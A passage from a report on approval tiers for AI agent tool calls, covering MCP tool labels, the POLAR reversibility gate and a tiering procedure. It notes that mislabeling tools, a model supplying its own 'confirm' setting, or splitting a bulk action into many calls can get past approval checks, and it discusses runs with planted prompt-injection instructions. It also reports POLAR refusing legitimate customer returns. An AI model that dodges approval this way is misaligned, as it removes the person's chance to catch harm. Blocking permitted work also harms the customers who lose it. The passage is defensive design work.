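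The 20 tools are the worrying ones because an agent relying on the labels would use them without asking for approval. Fourteen were R4 in the registry, and ten of those were labeled read-only. Some of these labels may be right, since many of the registry's draft classes changed on review and it isn't a reliable standard for checking them.

Some clients already give developers an incentive to label their tools safe. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the code of 41 popular open-source programs and libraries that run agents. One of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, normally asks for approval before each MCP call, but it skips the prompt if the tool is labeled read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed to outside systems. If the prompts annoy users, a developer can stop them by changing two labels. The developer can do this without lying, because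 "destructive" is vague enough to interpret generously.

Sixteen of the 25 applications and all 16 programming libraries had no approval step unless someone configured one. Nobody would gain from changing the labels in these 32 of the 41, because there is no higher tier to lower a call from. A company using one of them has to set up approval before making exceptions to it.

Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every application asked before using a tool unless the tool was labeled safe. They paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the call could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, with the remainder involving destructive tools mislabeled as safe. Applications would also ask more often about tools that looked destructive but weren't, in 82.6% of pairs instead of 32.5%. Developers would then have a strong reason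 to label their tools safe, whether or not the label was accurate.

Some tools have a built-in confirmation, such as a setting named confirm that must be true before the tool deletes anything. In five of the programs that Yao and colleagues ran, the model supplied the setting itself. A confirmation that the model can supply doesn't show that a person approved the action.

### POLAR: scoring the way back

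A company can avoid relying on developers' labels by writing its own rules about what undoes what. Kang and colleagues did this with POLAR, the gate described earlier that gives a sequence of steps the score of its worst step. It was published in October 2026. A person writes rules for each tool that changes something, using five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
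| inverse_of | Another tool exactly undoes this one | Restoring a trashed file | w |
| bounded_reversibility | The tool can reverse its own effect while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| compensates | Another call makes up for this one at a named cost | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| irreversibly_consumes | The tool uses something up for good | Spending a single-use travel certificate | 0 |
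| external_side_effect | The effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

Here w is the rule writer's confidence in the rule, up to 1. The rule writer also sets the loss, a weight from 0 to just under 1, for each kind of named cost, such as a cancellation fee.

Before each call that would change something, POLAR reads the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls. It works backward through the proposed calls, looking for a rule that reverses each one and checking any condition against the current state. If it can't find a way to reverse all of them, or the best way scores below 0.80, it replaces the agent's call with a refusal.

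Suppose w is 0.95 for changing a flight. If the rule writer puts the loss at 0.10, the score is 0.855 and the call runs. If the rule writer puts it at 0.20, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the call. Whether a customer gets a new flight can therefore depend on a small difference in how the rule writer judges a fee.

The 0.80 threshold matters just as much, and Kang and colleagues didn't derive it from any measure of harm. They looked at 996 logged decisions for which POLAR had found at least one possible way to recover. In the airline tasks, all of these decisions had an option that passed at a threshold of 0.50, but only 36.6% did at 0.80 and 17.6% at 0.85. In the retail tasks, changing the threshold within the range 0.50 to 0.85 made no difference.

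The main test used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each model attempted 150 runs in each setting, with and without POLAR. The table shows the change in average reward, a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task correctly. The last two models had the highest airline scores without POLAR.

| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
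|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

All four weaker models improved on airline tasks, and these gains are among the eight improvements mentioned earlier. The two stronger models did worse there. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse. Llama improved, but its gain disappeared when Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that both finished without errors.

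The retail losses probably come from the calls POLAR blocked. In retail, it most often refused returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because they have effects outside the system. It refused 150 returns and 103 exchanges from GPT-OSS-120B alone. A return is the standard way to undo a purchase, so POLAR was blocking a form of recovery even though it is meant to keep actions recoverable. It also couldn't take into account that the customer had asked for the return. POLAR has another mode that asks the customer for consent instead of refusing, but the surviving records were too inconsistent for Kang and colleagues to report how well it worked.

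The airline gains may not come from searching for a way to recover either. A weak agent may just do better when it makes fewer changes. Kang and colleagues tried a version that recognized only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests.

Nobody judged whether the blocked calls would have done harm, so any of them might have been disastrous or routine. For a company, the most useful part of POLAR is probably its written explanation of each refusal, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

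### Which prompts disappear?

Waghmare and Sufi tested more directly how recoverability affects approval prompts. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the calls that would have needed approval under different policies. In 1,209 runs, the agent had an ordinary task. In the other 949, someone had planted instructions in the material the agent read to trick it into doing something else.

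One policy treated additions to a file as recoverable if the software had saved a private copy first. The recordings contained 59 such additions, and 15 met the conditions. Saving a copy removed these approval requests:

| Runs | Requests without saved copies | Requests with saved copies | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,904 | 1,903 | 1 |
| With planted instructions | 765 | 751 | 14 |

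Skipping approval for recoverable actions let only one more of the 770 successful ordinary runs finish without any prompts, for a total of 120. Additions to files were rare in these recordings, and most of the prompts concerned other things. A company whose agents edit documents all day would avoid far more prompts, but one that only handles bookings might build a backup system and notice no difference. A company can find out which case it is in by counting its current approval requests by tool before it builds anything.

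Fourteen of the 15 approval requests that disappeared came from runs with planted instructions. The additions in those requests may have been part of the user's own task, since an agent in such a run also does ordinary work. The policy still required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks discussed earlier. But a request to approve adding a strange paragraph to a file might have been the user's first sign that something was wrong, and undoing the edit later wouldn't restore that warning.

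The copies and approvals were simulated, and all the runs came from one older model, so other systems will have the same underlying problem but not the same 14-to-one ratio. An approval prompt can prevent a loss, and it also shows a person what the agent is doing. Recoverability can replace only the protection against loss. An immediate notice that includes the text the agent added can still show a person some of what the agent is doing, if someone reads it.

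### A decision procedure

Putting an action in a low tier gives it standing approval, because one decision covers many future calls. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, kind of input or resource, and keeping it revocable. It also recommends using fixed rules to sort calls into tiers, because a model that reads the same planted instructions as the agent might label a dangerous call low-risk.

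The harness can apply the following rules before each call. It should count an answer it can't establish as a failed check.

```python
def choose_tier(call):
    checks = [
        call.harm_before_reversal <= MAX_INTERIM_HARM,
        copy_confirmed(call) and not agent_can_destroy_copy(call),
        call.undo_window >= SLOWEST_DETECTION + call.restore_time,
        person_who_can_reverse_is_reachable(call),
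        dependants_covered(call),
        outsiders_covered(call),
        items_changed_so_far() + call.items <= MAX_ITEMS,
        possible_costs_so_far() + call.max_cost <= BUDGET,
    ]
    return "notify" if all(checks) else "approve"
```

Under the first check, a call needs approval if its effects would be intolerable even for the time it takes to reverse them, however good the backup is. The second check applies the capture rule, and also fails if the agent could permanently delete the backup with any credential it can access.

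The call meets the deadline if the shortest undo window among its effects leaves enough time for the company's slowest past detection plus a restore. It meets the authority condition if a particular person has permission to reverse it and is on duty. Dependants are the linked rows, programs and later steps that rely on what the call changes, and they pass if the saved copy covers them or if nothing will use the changed data before someone checks it. Outside parties pass if none of them will see or act on the change before it can be undone, or if they have agreed in advance to a remedy at a known cost.

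The volume cap should reflect how much a person can review. If checking a trashed file takes 30 seconds and the employee will realistically spend ten minutes a day on it, the cap is 20 files a day. The harness has to count items across all calls and agents, because an agent could otherwise get around a limit of 20 per call by making more calls. The spending cap is based on the worst case, like the limit on open bookings described earlier. It is one way to set the pre-approved budget that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for compensable actions.

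After the call, the harness sends a notice of what changed, how to reverse it and by when. People stop paying attention to notices just as they do to prompts, so routine changes should go into one daily list if the undo window is long enough. The notice should go to someone who can reverse the change, not to an unread shared mailbox.

The next call should also return to the approval tier automatically if a backup fails, a notice can't be delivered or the responsible person goes on leave. It makes sense to do the same after someone reverses a call, at least until a person has found out why the agent made it, because the agent may repeat a mistake such as misreading a folder name.

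### Three calls

Suppose a company keeps trashed files for 30 days, and the longest it has taken to notice a missing file is 12 days. The agent can't empty the trash, and the employee who gives it tasks can restore files. The volume cap is 20 files a day. The agent proposes first to trash one old draft, then 400 files from an archive, and finally to email a client with a 30-minute hold.

| Check | Trash one draft | Trash 400 files | Queue the email | Release the email |
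|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before reversal | Small | Possibly large | None | Depends on the content |
| Copy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Deadline | Pass | Pass | Pass, if someone checks within 30 minutes | Fail |
| Authority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Dependants | Pass | Fail: the invoicing program reads one of the files | Pass | Pass |
| Outside parties | Pass | Fail: a client can open six of the files | Pass | Fail |
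| Volume | 1 of 20 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Spending | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Result | Act, then notify | Ask once for the batch | Act, then notify | Ask |

The single draft skips approval. The employee sees it in that day's list with a link to restore it.

The bulk move uses the same tool and trash, but it needs approval. Even if the agent leaves out the invoicing file and the client's six files, the other 393 are far over the cap. The agent has already trashed one file that day, so if it tries to trash these one at a time, the first 19 calls go through and the next needs approval. The approval request should cover the whole batch and flag the files that failed other checks, since a reviewer is unlikely to read 400 names.

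The trash is still useful after someone approves the move, because the approver can make mistakes too. With the earlier figures, the 30-day window alone left a loss of about $6 per call, and an approver who catches 80% of the mistakes would reduce that to a little over $1.

Queueing the email can go ahead without approval while the employee is at work. At 3 a.m. it fails the deadline check unless the hold lasts until morning. Releasing the email needs approval in either case, because nobody can take back what the client has read. The hold only lets the employee approve several messages together at a convenient time. A company could let some messages go out automatically, such as appointment reminders with fixed wording sent to the address on file. These would be in a lower tier because the company limits what the agent can send and to whom.

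The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Most undo-send features release the message when the timer runs out, which treats silence as consent. AWS recommends blocking the action when no reviewer responds in time. For the client's email, that means leaving it in the queue as a draft and telling the agent that it hasn't been sent.
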